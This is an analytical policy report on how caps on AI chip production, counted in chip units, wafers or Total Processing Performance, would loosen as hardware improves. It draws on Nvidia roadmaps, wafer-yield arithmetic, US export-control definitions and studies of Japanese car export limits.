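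### How large a package can get

Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, give some idea of the physical limits. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reported in March 2025 that the company had announced a package with four dies of nearly the maximum size and a terabyte of memory. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia had dropped this design for one with two dies and about half the performance. It attributed the change to manufacturing concerns and described how hard it is to connect four such dies and cool them along with 16 stacks of memory. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* cites Taiwanese reports that the larger package warps.

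Nvidia has not confirmed the change. When Tom's Hardware asked in July about a reported delay to the rack meant for Rubin Ultra, a representative replied only, "Our roadmap is intact" (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). In November, TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) still described the four-die version as "reportedly scaled back". The reports are unofficial but consistent with one another, so a forecast should not assume four dies per package in 2027.

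If they are right, the cancellation is weaker evidence about a capped market than it seems. Today Nvidia loses little by selling two two-die packages in place of one four-die package. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* that the four dies will share a board. Under a cap on packages, the second package would need a second permit. If permits were worth $30,000, it would make sense for Nvidia to spend up to that much extra on each four-die package, for instance on better cooling or on discarding the ones that warp. A cap on boards would not create this incentive, since both versions fit on one board.

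Shortages of memory and packaging capacity would also hold back stronger chips less than they do now. In Nvidia's current process, according to a film shown during the October speech, the packaging plant attaches 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks to one large silicon base, which makes 16 packages. The same base could carry eight packages with four dies and 16 stacks each. If a cap halved the number of packages, the same memory supply and packaging capacity would be enough to put twice as much in each one. Heat and warping would still be problems, because they depend on the size of a single package. The planned Rubin Ultra rack would have drawn 600 kilowatts for 144 packages, or about 4 kilowatts per package including the rest of the equipment, so Nvidia evidently thought it could supply that much power and remove the heat.

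The extra growth would probably come as a jump in the first few years, as producers dropped weak models and enlarged packages to the largest size they could make reliable. After that, compute per unit could grow only as fast as the silicon and its designs improved.

### Japanese cars in the 1980s

Economists have studied this response most closely under Japan's limits on car exports to the United States. On 1 May 1981 the Japanese government announced that it would limit these exports to 1.68 million cars between April 1981 and March 1982, with small separate allowances for utility vehicles and Puerto Rico. The trade ministry gave each manufacturer a fixed share. The limit applied to the number of cars, regardless of their value.

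Feenstra collected prices and features of 22 Japanese models for 1980 to 1982. He used a regression to estimate how much of a car's price its features explained, including its length, weight, horsepower and fuel economy, and whether a five-speed gearbox or air conditioning came as standard. The price that the regression predicts from a car's features is his measure of its quality. If the actual price rises faster than the predicted one, buyers are paying more for the same car. He made similar estimates for American cars, with these results for 1980 to 1981:

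| | Change in average price | Change in quality per car |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese imports | +19.8% | +6.0% |
| Small US cars | +11.4% | +0.7% |
| Large US cars | +16.8% | +4.7% |

Feenstra used small US cars to estimate what would have happened without the limit. By that estimate, the limit raised Japanese prices by 8.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of that (5.3 points) came from better cars, and the rest was a plain price increase. Imports grew most for expensive models that had improved. The Datsun 810 Maxima, for example, became heavier and came with air conditioning and an automatic gearbox. The number of cars in his sample fell by about 3 percent, but quality per car rose by more, so the total "car services" Americans imported from Japan rose by almost 3 percent.

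The two-thirds figure is less certain than its frequent repetition in economics suggests. With large US cars as the comparison, the limit would account for 3 percentage points of the price rise, and quality for 1.3 of those points, or a little over 40 percent. Manufacturers must also have planned some of the improvements before the limit was announced, because Feenstra's 1981 prices date from March or April, just before the announcement. They may have expected a limit, since two senators had introduced a bill in February to impose one.

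His later paper, *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988), makes a stronger case by comparing cars with compact trucks from 1979 to 1985. The trucks faced a 25 percent tariff instead of a limit on numbers. Cars improved substantially, while the evidence for trucks was ambiguous, roughly as Rodriguez's theory predicts. *Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos* found similar upgrading in Japanese cars sold in France and Germany between 1981 and 1983. Boorstein and Feenstra estimated that the quality of US steel imports rose 7.4 percent under the limits of 1969 to 1974, with the largest rise in the first year. This fits an early jump better than a permanently faster rate of improvement.

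This kind of upgrading also wastes money. In another paper on the car limits, Feenstra estimated the loss at a quarter to a third of the value of the upgrading, because buyers got features they would not have chosen if they were priced at cost. A capped chip industry would have similar losses from oversized packages and extra cooling.

Chip producers would have the same reason to upgrade as the carmakers, and probably a stronger one. A family that needs two cars cannot replace them with one that is twice as good, but a data centre can often replace two chips with one that is twice as fast. American buyers could also turn to cars from other countries, while a worldwide cap would leave no uncapped supplier of new chips. However, upgrading may be harder for chip producers. Nvidia's best chips are already close to the limits of manufacturing, whereas the Japanese carmakers mostly sold small cars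 and could move into larger classes that others already knew how to build.

The car studies therefore can't be used to estimate how much to add to the yearly growth rate for chips, but they do suggest a precaution for the first year of a unit cap. Officials can set the quota as if every unit will be the strongest chip on sale, rather than the average one, so that a switch away from weak models cannot push compute above the level they intended.

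## How much compute a fixed number of wafers admits each year

A cap on wafers also loosens as hardware improves, but more slowly than a cap on chips. From Nvidia's A100 to Rubin, 16-bit performance per wafer grew by about 35 percent a year and TPP per wafer by about 53 percent. Per chip, they grew by 50 and 70 percent a year, respectively. Chips improved faster because Rubin has two compute dies and the A100 had one.

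### From a blank wafer to a number of chips

Compute per wafer is the number of whole dies on the wafer, times the share that work, times the performance of each die. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

N ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's usable diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete dies along the edge, where a rectangular grid runs off a round wafer.

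Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how Epoch estimates the wafers and memory that AI chips consume, assumes that the outer 3 millimetres of a 300-millimetre wafer are unusable, leaving a usable diameter of 294 millimetres. Dividing the usable area by the H100's die area of 814 square millimetres gives 83.4. Subtracting 22.9 to account for partial dies at the edge leaves 60.5, or about 60 dies per wafer.

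Exact die sizes for the later chips are not public. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* puts each Blackwell die at over 800 square millimetres, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives around 800 for Rubin. They can't be much larger, because lithography machines limit a die to about 858 square millimetres, according to a magazine article on Readly (2024). A wafer holds 61 dies of 800 square millimetres or 56 of 858, so using 60 for every chip is off by at most 7 percent.

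The share of dies that work is much less certain. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, the share of flawless dies is

Y = e^(−S × D)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reported 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2020, which would leave only 41 to 44 percent of H100-sized dies flawless. The usable share is higher, partly because manufacturers also sell dies with defects. HWCooling infers from a diagram that each Rubin die contains 124 processor blocks. Nvidia sells the two-die chip with 224 blocks working, so each die can have a dozen faulty blocks and still go into a flagship product.

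Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85 percent. The table assumes 60 dies per wafer and a 70 percent yield for every chip, and it ignores the few percent of chips that fail during packaging. One wafer then provides 42 working dies, enough for 42 H100s or 21 Rubins.

| Chip | TSMC process | Chips per wafer | 16-bit, quadrillion operations per second per wafer | 8-bit, quadrillion operations per second per wafer | TPP per wafer, millions |
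|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7 nm | 42 | 13 | 26 | 0.21 |
| H100 | 5 nm family | 42 | 42 | 83 | 0.66 |
| B200 | 5 nm family | 21 | 53 | 105 | 0.84 |
| B300 | 5 nm family | 21 | 53 | 105 | 1.26 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 21 | 84 | 368 | 2.94 |

Equal yields are a simplification. Rubin's process is newer, and if only 60 percent of its dies worked, the figures in its row would fall by a seventh. Yields also change while a chip is on sale, because defects become rarer as a process matures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* shows this pattern. A rise in yield from 50 to 85 percent would give 70 percent more chips from the same wafers. That gain can happen only once per process, and the next process may start with a lower yield.

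### More dies per package, and smaller dies

The easiest response to a unit cap is to put more silicon in each package. This doesn't get around a wafer cap, because four dies use the same share of a wafer in one package as in two. Rubin Ultra, for example, reportedly changed from four dies per package to two. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays a Taiwanese report that TSMC's overall wafer starts would stay the same. After the change, a unit cap would have admitted about half as much compute, while a wafer cap would have admitted the same amount.

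A producer short of wafers would instead try to get more out of each one, for example by making smaller dies. About 134 dies half the size of the H100's fit on a wafer. Together they have the area of 67 full-sized dies, which is more than would actually fit, because smaller dies waste less silicon at the wafer's edge. Each defect also ruins less silicon. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, 67 percent of the half-sized dies would be flawless, compared with 44 percent of the full-sized ones. The wafer would then provide as much flawless silicon as 45 H100 dies instead of 27. The real gain would be smaller, since manufacturers can already use many large dies with defects, and links between small dies take up area and power. But a wafer cap would still make designs like AMD's, with its eight small compute dies, more attractive.

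Producers could also favour designs that devote more of the die to arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* estimated that the Rubin CPX, which has one compute die, would perform 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 33,300 trillion for an ordinary Rubin, which has two. The CPX would therefore perform 20 percent more operations per die. Some buyers would also accept chips that run faster but use more electricity, as they would under a unit cap.

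### Transistors, design and shorter numbers

Most of the growth in compute per wafer did not depend on a cap. The table divides the 14-fold rise in TPP per wafer since the A100 into three sources, assuming equal die sizes and yields.

| Source of growth, A100 to Rubin | Increase | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors per die | 3.1-fold | 20% |
| More 16-bit performance per transistor | 2.1-fold | 12% |
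| Faster 8-bit work relative to 16-bit | 2.2-fold | 13% |
| All three together | 14-fold | 53% |

The number of transistors per die has grown fairly steadily. AnandTech lists 54 billion for the A100, 80 billion for the H100 and 104 billion for each Blackwell die. Nvidia gives 336 billion for a Rubin chip, or 168 billion for each of its two main dies. The count per die may be slightly lower, because the total probably includes the small separate dies that handle input and output.

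The gain in performance per transistor came almost entirely from the H100. It had about one and a half times as many transistors as the A100 but more than three times the 16-bit performance, because it also had better circuits and a faster clock. From the H100 to Rubin, transistors and 16-bit performance per die both roughly doubled, so performance per transistor barely changed. Circuit designers may find another improvement like the H100's, but the four years of data since then give no reason to assume one every generation.

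The rest comes from shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs fewer transistors than one for 16-bit numbers, so designers can fit more of them on a wafer. Nvidia doubled the work that each of Rubin's matrix units does per clock cycle, but only for 4-bit and 8-bit formats, according to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*. A wafer of B300s performs 50 percent more 4-bit operations than a wafer of B200s, even though both chips are made with the same process. SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia made room for more 4-bit circuits by removing some of the circuits for longer formats.

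These trades make the chips worse for other users. HWCooling notes that Rubin is slower than the H100's generation in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Nvidia's datasheet lists Rubin at only 250 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, compared with 17,500 trillion on the 8-bit floating-point numbers that AI developers prefer. A wafer cap gives producers an added reason to make such trades.

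If the 35 percent rate continued, a fixed wafer cap would admit 4.5 times as much compute after five years. At 53 percent, it would admit 8.4 times as much. A unit cap would admit 7.6 times as much at 50 percent and 14 times as much at 70 percent. Of the three sources, denser transistors are the most likely to continue for several more years. In its 2025 annual report, TSMC describes good progress on its 2-nanometre process and two successors, one of which it says greatly improves logic density.

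### Dean's forecast and what Nvidia built

In April 2025, Dean forecast that a Rubin chip would perform 6,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, six times as many as the H100, three years after the H100 was the standard chip. He attributed a factor of 2.4 to a larger silicon area and a factor of 2.5 to more performance per unit of area.

The sixfold rise equals growth of 82 percent a year, which is how fast a unit cap would loosen if producers filled it with the newest chips. Only the 2.5-fold part of the rise would loosen a wafer cap, at 36 percent a year. Dean took his growth rate for performance per area from Epoch AI's trend of roughly 1.35-fold a year. Epoch measured that trend per chip, but it approximates growth per area as long as dies stay about the same size, as they did from the A100 to the H100.

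From the B200 to Rubin, he expected a 1.2-fold gain from larger dies, 1.7-fold from TSMC's newer process and 1.1-fold from other improvements. Those factors multiply to about 2.2, slightly less than the 2.4-fold step he forecast.

| H100 to Rubin | Dean's forecast | Rubin in 16-bit work | Rubin in TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 6.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 8.8-fold |
| Compute-die area per chip | 2.4-fold | about 2.0-fold | about 2.0-fold |
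| Performance per area | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Growth per chip, over three years | 82% a year | 59% a year | 107% a year |
| Growth per area, over three years | 36% a year | 26% a year | 64% a year |

Rubin's 16-bit performance was a third below the forecast, but its TPP, the unit in which Dean defines H100-equivalents, was almost 50% above it. Nvidia devoted much of the new process's advantage to number formats shorter than 16 bits, which a forecast in 16-bit operations could not capture. SemiAnalysis had expected 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without shortcuts, but Nvidia's datasheet gives 35,000 trillion on that basis.

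The forecast for area was also too high. Two compute dies with a combined 2.4 times the H100's area would each measure about 980 square millimetres, well beyond what a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia did add silicon by moving input and output circuits to separate small dies. It has not published their size, so the total area may be closer to Dean's figure than the table shows.

The yearly rates also depend on the interval. Dean counted three years, from 2024, when the H100 was in wide use, to 2027, when he expected Rubin to be. The two chips' first shipments are almost four years apart. Over that longer period, performance per area grew by 20 percent a year in 16-bit work and 46 percent a year in TPP, and Dean's 2.5-fold increase would be 26 percent a year. His 36 percent is close to the 16-bit rate since the A100, so it remains a reasonable planning figure for a wafer cap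 over many years, though it is too low for developers who use 8-bit formats.

A wafer cap would still have prevented most of the growth in AI chip production that Dean projected for the whole industry. He expected yearly production to grow from 3 million H100-sized pieces of silicon in 2023 to 25 million in 2027. He also expected average performance per area to rise from 0.66 to 2.4 times the H100's, helped near the end of that period by AI companies using their own models to design specialised chips. Together, these increases would raise yearly production from 2 million to 60 million H100-equivalents. If governments had held the silicon area at its 2023 level, production in 2027 would have been 7.2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than three times the 2023 total but only about an eighth of his forecast without a cap.

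### Which wafers count

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity* (2023) already measures a chip factory's capacity in wafer starts per year and a packaging plant's in packages per year. Under eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, which relies on this definition, companies that receive federal chip subsidies may not, for ten years, make significant deals to materially expand capacity in certain foreign countries. A rule text in the Federal Register defines a material expansion of an existing plant as growth of more than 5 percent through added cleanrooms, production lines or other space. Getting twice as much compute from each wafer does not count as expansion under that definition.

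A cap on AI wafers needs a more detailed definition, starting with the manufacturing process. TSMC calls everything at 7 nanometres and below "advanced", according to SemiWiki, while Epoch AI's data start at 5 nanometres. The labels are also imprecise. Nvidia's "4N" process, for instance, belongs to TSMC's 5-nanometre family. If one quota covered everything from 7 nanometres down, a wafer of A100s would count the same as a wafer of Rubins, which provides 14 times the TPP.

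Producers would therefore move to the newest process as soon as they could. Nvidia made such a move in March 2026, though for other reasons. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia redirected TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin when sales to China stalled. The H200 has the same compute die as the H100, so with the yields assumed above, each wafer moved to Rubin provides 4.4 times as much TPP.

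The newest lines are large enough for a much bigger shift. Epoch AI's estimates imply that AI chips used about 380,000 of the 3.8 million advanced wafers that factories produced in 2025. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines produce around 150,000 wafers a month, so they could supply 380,000 wafers in under three months. If governments froze AI production at 380,000 wafers a year and Rubin chips filled the whole quota, those wafers would provide about 8 million chips, worth 32 million H100-equivalents in 16-bit work and 71 million in 8-bit work. Even the lower figure is more than the industry had sold in total by the end of 2025. The quota would not slow this shift, though shortages of memory and packaging would.

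Governments could set a separate wafer quota for each manufacturing process, and keep the quota for a new process at zero until they allocate wafers to it. This would stop producers from gaining compute by switching processes. But officials would have to decide how many old wafers one new wafer replaces. Compute per wafer would also still grow within each process, as it did from the B200 to the B300.

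A quota that counted only wafers from the newest process would leave a loophole. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Cutting-Edge Rubin AI Chips Could Roll Out From TSMC By Year-End* reports that Rubin's input and output dies are made on a 5-nanometre process. If only 3-nanometre wafers counted, Nvidia could keep these circuits outside the quota and use the space freed on the compute dies for more arithmetic. SemiAnalysis describes the same benefit from this design, which Nvidia chose without any quota. Producers could also move some of the memory inside the compute die to dies made on an older process.

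A larger question is whether the quota should count high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make in separate factories, mostly on a different kind of wafer. CNAS notes that it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the amount in each chip has grown from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 288 in Rubin. If memory wafers counted toward the same quota, a producer could cut memory to make room for more compute dies. A separate memory quota would prevent this, though it would limit memory rather than arithmetic. Leaving memory out is simpler, but the rule would then have to specify whether the logic wafers used for parts of memory chips count.

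The interposer, the wiring layer under the dies, is a poor basis for a quota. Older Nvidia chips sit on one continuous piece of silicon, but Nvidia switched to small silicon bridges with Blackwell, as TechInsights found when it took a chip apart (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025). A quota on interposer silicon would have shown production falling just as compute per chip rose 2.5-fold. Adding packaging wafers to logic wafers would also distort the total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, while Nvidia's estimated share of advanced logic comes to only about 280,000 wafers.

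Some factories bond two finished wafers face to face before cutting them. US law counts such a stack as one wafer when measuring the capacity of a plant built for this method. If a quota used that definition, a producer could bond two compute wafers and use only one permit. Counting blank wafers as they enter production avoids the problem.

### What inspectors can learn at a factory

Inspectors in a fab can count the blank wafers that enter production and compare the total with deliveries from wafer suppliers. They should count each wafer at entry because it may later move to another fab. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that TSMC sends some 3-nanometre wafers to other fabs for certain layers. Inspectors also cannot rely on a plant's official capacity, since TSMC has run some lines above 100 percent of capacity, in part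 by delaying maintenance.

Outsiders have to estimate wafer output from much rougher data. TSMC publishes its revenue from each process, and Epoch AI divides the 3-nanometre revenue by an assumed price of around $20,000 per wafer. Its estimates for each quarter of 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis. Inspectors with access to production records could remove most of this uncertainty about total wafers.

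They would still have to work out which wafers are for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of advanced logic went to the four largest American AI chip designers in 2025. Its *AI chip supply chain constraints* assumes a longer delay between making a wafer and selling the chip, and estimates about 12 percent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* gives just under 60 percent for 2026 and forecasts 86 percent for 2027, but it covers only 3-nanometre wafers and includes ordinary processors and networking chips for AI servers. A Rubin rack has one ordinary processor for every two AI chips, so including these processors in a quota would noticeably change how many AI chips it allows.

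Subtraction does not solve the problem, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* groups every wafer it cannot assign to the four designers under "Other". That category may include phone chips, AI chips from smaller companies, idle capacity and errors in the estimates. If even one percent of the 3.8 million advanced wafers made in 2025 were mislabelled, the error would be 38,000 wafers, enough for about 800,000 Rubin chips, or 7 million H100-equivalents in 8-bit work.

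Inspectors can learn more by looking at the chip designs. Each design needs its own set of masks, so a fab could register every set and record which wafers pass through it. The die size is also visible on the wafer, which holds about 60 AI dies or 600 phone-sized ones. Size alone isn't conclusive, because some networking chips are also large and a producer could divide an AI processor into small dies. The people who work on a design know what it is for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, including for checking claims about chip production.

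Inspectors can't tell from wafer numbers alone how many working chips a factory has made. At the yields Epoch AI considers typical, 100,000 Rubin wafers could provide 1.5 million to 2.5 million chips. To narrow that range, inspectors would need the factory's test results, which manufacturers guard closely, or a count at the packaging plant. A packaging count would also help them find dies that a producer had stored or diverted.

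Even an exact count of chips would leave their performance unknown. The B200 and B300 are made with the same process and have dies of about the same size, so they look the same in a count of wafers or packages, although a B300 has 50 percent more TPP.

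## Total Processing Performance as a unit of account

A quota in performance units needs an official rating for every chip model. The US government already has such a rating, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which it uses mainly to decide which chips need an export licence. A government could also add up the TPP of every chip sold in a year and cap the total.

### The legal definition

Technical notes to the export classification 3A090, which covers high-end AI chips, define TPP. The current wording comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its formula is

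TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), and multiplying matrices consists almost entirely of such steps. Datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Its datasheet lists 989 trillion operations, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

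The notes also settle points that a seller might dispute. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied, so multiplying a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one counts as a 16-bit operation, whatever the length of the running total, which is often 32 bits. If a chip works in several formats, its TPP is the highest it reaches in any of them. The rule uses dense speeds, which exclude skipped multiplications by zero. Including them would double the H100's rating to about 31,700.

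TPP counts the processing units on all dies in a package together. Nvidia has changed whether it calls a die or a package a GPU, but this doesn't affect a total measured in TPP.

The rule calculates a chip's TPP from the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its documents, so nobody has to run the chip. The same chip can have more than one rated speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the standalone B300, which gives a TPP of 54,000. In Nvidia's rack systems, the chip is rated at 15,000 trillion, which gives a TPP of 60,000. Officials running a quota would have to rate each version separately and make sure that buyers could not speed up the slower one.

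### Performance density and the licence thresholds

A threshold on TPP alone would be easy to get around, because a buyer could link many small chips that each fell below it. The 2023 rule therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area covers every logic die in the package made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that all leading processes use. Performance density can also be used to convert a wafer cap into a performance cap, because multiplying it by the area of working dies on a wafer gives the wafer's total TPP. For the H100, that is 19.4 × 814 mm² × 42 dies, or about 0.66 million TPP.

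| Chip | Speed that sets the TPP, trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | about 1,600 | about 38 |
| Rubin | 17,500 at 8 bits | 140,000 | over 1,600 | under 88 |

Chips that reach the following thresholds need a licence for export to China and a number of other countries.

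| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper (3A090.a) |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | upper (3A090.a) |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | lower (3A090.b) |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | lower (3A090.b) |
| all other combinations | | outside 3A090 |

Exporters of chips in the lower category can use a faster procedure. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is at least 4,800. For some sales to China, a separate 2026 rule also takes memory bandwidth into account.

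The A100 is just above both 4,800 TPP and a performance density of 5.92. The H20 is just below 2,400 TPP and a density of 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until 2025. Nvidia made the H20 from the H100's die and disabled most of the arithmetic circuits, which still count as die area and so lower the chip's density. Under a wafer cap, however, each H20 would use up as much of the quota as an H100.

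### When shorter numbers raise TPP

Multiplying by bit length is meant to make chips comparable when they use different number formats. In the rule's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. This works for any chip that runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The next table shows TPP calculated from each format on Nvidia's datasheets.

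| Chip | From 16-bit speed | From 8-bit speed | From 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | no 4-bit format |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The B300 triples its speed from 8 to 4 bits, and Rubin more than quadruples its speed from 16 to 8, so a shorter format sets each chip's rating. AMD's MI355X, by contrast, performs about 10,000 trillion operations per second with either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers, yet its TPP is about 40,000 at 4 bits and about 60,000 at 6 bits.

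No weight for bit length is perfect. Halving the length of the numbers halves the data the chip has to move, and TPP's weights match that. But a multiplier for numbers half as long takes up much less than half the space, about a quarter in the simplest designs. Designers who add more short-format multipliers can therefore more than double the speed, as Nvidia did with Rubin.

Under a quota, the higher a chip's TPP rating, the fewer chips the seller can sell. The B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic would use up an extra 20,000 TPP per chip, with no benefit to buyers who work in 8-bit formats. Nvidia might sell them a version with 4-bit speed limited to 10,000 trillion operations per second. Inspectors would then need to know whether the limit was permanent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes how Intel disabled one set of instructions on its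 2021 desktop processors, first through microcode (low-level software on the chip) and later by physically fusing it off. Only physical fusing would be secure enough for a quota.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP counts only arithmetic, but in much AI work fetching the numbers from memory takes longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* explains that a language model runs in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes all of the input text in parallel. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it must read stored data about all the earlier ones. Decoding involves little arithmetic per byte read, so its speed often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the die.

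The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. A model with 50 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. To produce one token, the chip reads the whole model once and performs about 100 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Token rates calculated from these figures are upper limits, because the figures ignore the stored data about earlier tokens.

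| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Time to read the model once | 15 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Time for one token's arithmetic | 0.05 ms | 0.34 ms |
| Tokens per second, one user | 67 | 80 |
| Tokens per second, very many users | 19,800 | 3,000 |

For a single user, the H20 is faster. With many users, a chip can read the model once and produce a token for each of them, so arithmetic becomes the limit and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, in line with its higher TPP. Long conversations make memory bandwidth more important again, since the chip has to read each user's stored data separately. TPP does not measure the bandwidth that made the H20 useful. In April 2025, the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of its links to other chips.

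TPP can also overstate an improvement. According to Epoch AI's figures, a rack of B300s performs 50 percent more 4-bit operations than a rack of B200s and has 54 percent more memory, but its memory bandwidth is the same 576 terabytes per second. Decoding that is already limited by memory bandwidth gains little from the higher TPP.

Most large models need many chips, which constantly exchange results. The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as before but had links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule dropped the link criterion (National Law Review, 2023), which closed the loophole. Since then, neither TPP nor the thresholds have taken links into account, so a Rubin that can exchange data at full speed with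 71 others has the same TPP as one that stands alone.

The share of its peak performance that a chip reaches also depends on its owner. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, put the share at 35 to 50 percent for well-optimised work and as low as 10 to 20 percent for the rest. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. Two companies with the same total TPP could therefore differ fivefold in how much arithmetic they do. A quota can hardly account for this, because the share depends on software that the owner can improve long after buying the chip.

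Shafiq and Biewer's larger concern is that new kinds of chips make peak speed a poor basis for comparison. The Groq LPU keeps its data on the die instead of in high-bandwidth memory and can move 150 terabytes per second, almost 19 times as much as a B200. Taalas builds a particular model permanently into the silicon, so a regulator would have to decide whether multiplying by a fixed number counts as a multiply-accumulate. They also argue that an operation on FuriosaAI's accelerator, which works on larger blocks of data than a GPU, does more than an ordinary one. This is less of a problem for TPP, because the legal definition breaks such operations into single multiply-accumulates. The larger blocks mainly reduce data movement, which TPP doesn't count on any chip.

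These gaps would matter more under a quota than they do for licensing. Japanese carmakers responded to a limit on the number of cars they could export by improving the cars. Chip producers limited to a fixed amount of TPP would have the same reason to add memory, bandwidth and faster links, which would not count toward the quota.

### Inference capacity has outgrown compute

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) describes Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which covers some of what TPP leaves out. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Li based both figures on the same sales data, so the difference comes from how each method rates a chip. If a performance cap had held total 8-bit compute constant while the mix of chips changed in the same way, the capacity to run agents would still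 have grown by about 77 percent. A performance cap therefore also loosens over time when the goal is to limit how many agents can run.

One year is too short to establish a trend. Nvidia's customers have been moving from servers with eight linked chips to racks with 72. That step probably accounts for part of the gain, and the industry can't repeat it every year. TPP would also show a smaller gap than 8-bit compute does, because it counts the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a general pattern, in which inference performance can improve much more than raw speed does.

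### Other ways to rate a chip

H100-equivalents are easier to picture than TPP, but they only restate another measure with the H100 set to one. A B300 is 2.5 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI uses, and 3.8 by TPP, which Dean uses. A treaty that used H100-equivalents would have to specify the conversion.

Bit-operations are another option, and TPP is already a simple version, since it counts each operation in proportion to its length. Engineers who compress AI models often multiply by the lengths of both inputs, so a 16-bit operation counts as much as four 8-bit ones. This count more closely reflects the size of the multiplier circuit. If the unit covered formats of up to 16 bits and the highest value still counted, the B300 would rate the same as the B200, and Rubin would rate 1.75 times as high as the B300, rather than 2.3 times as under TPP. A quota in this unit would give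 producers an even stronger reason to move to short formats, because the extra 4-bit speed of a chip like the B300 would not use up any of the quota.

Spending is easy to audit, but it is a poor unit because the compute a dollar buys varies by chip. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much compute as a dollar spent on the H100 and H200, and a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much. A cap on spending would favour companies that design their own chips and pay no markup to Nvidia.

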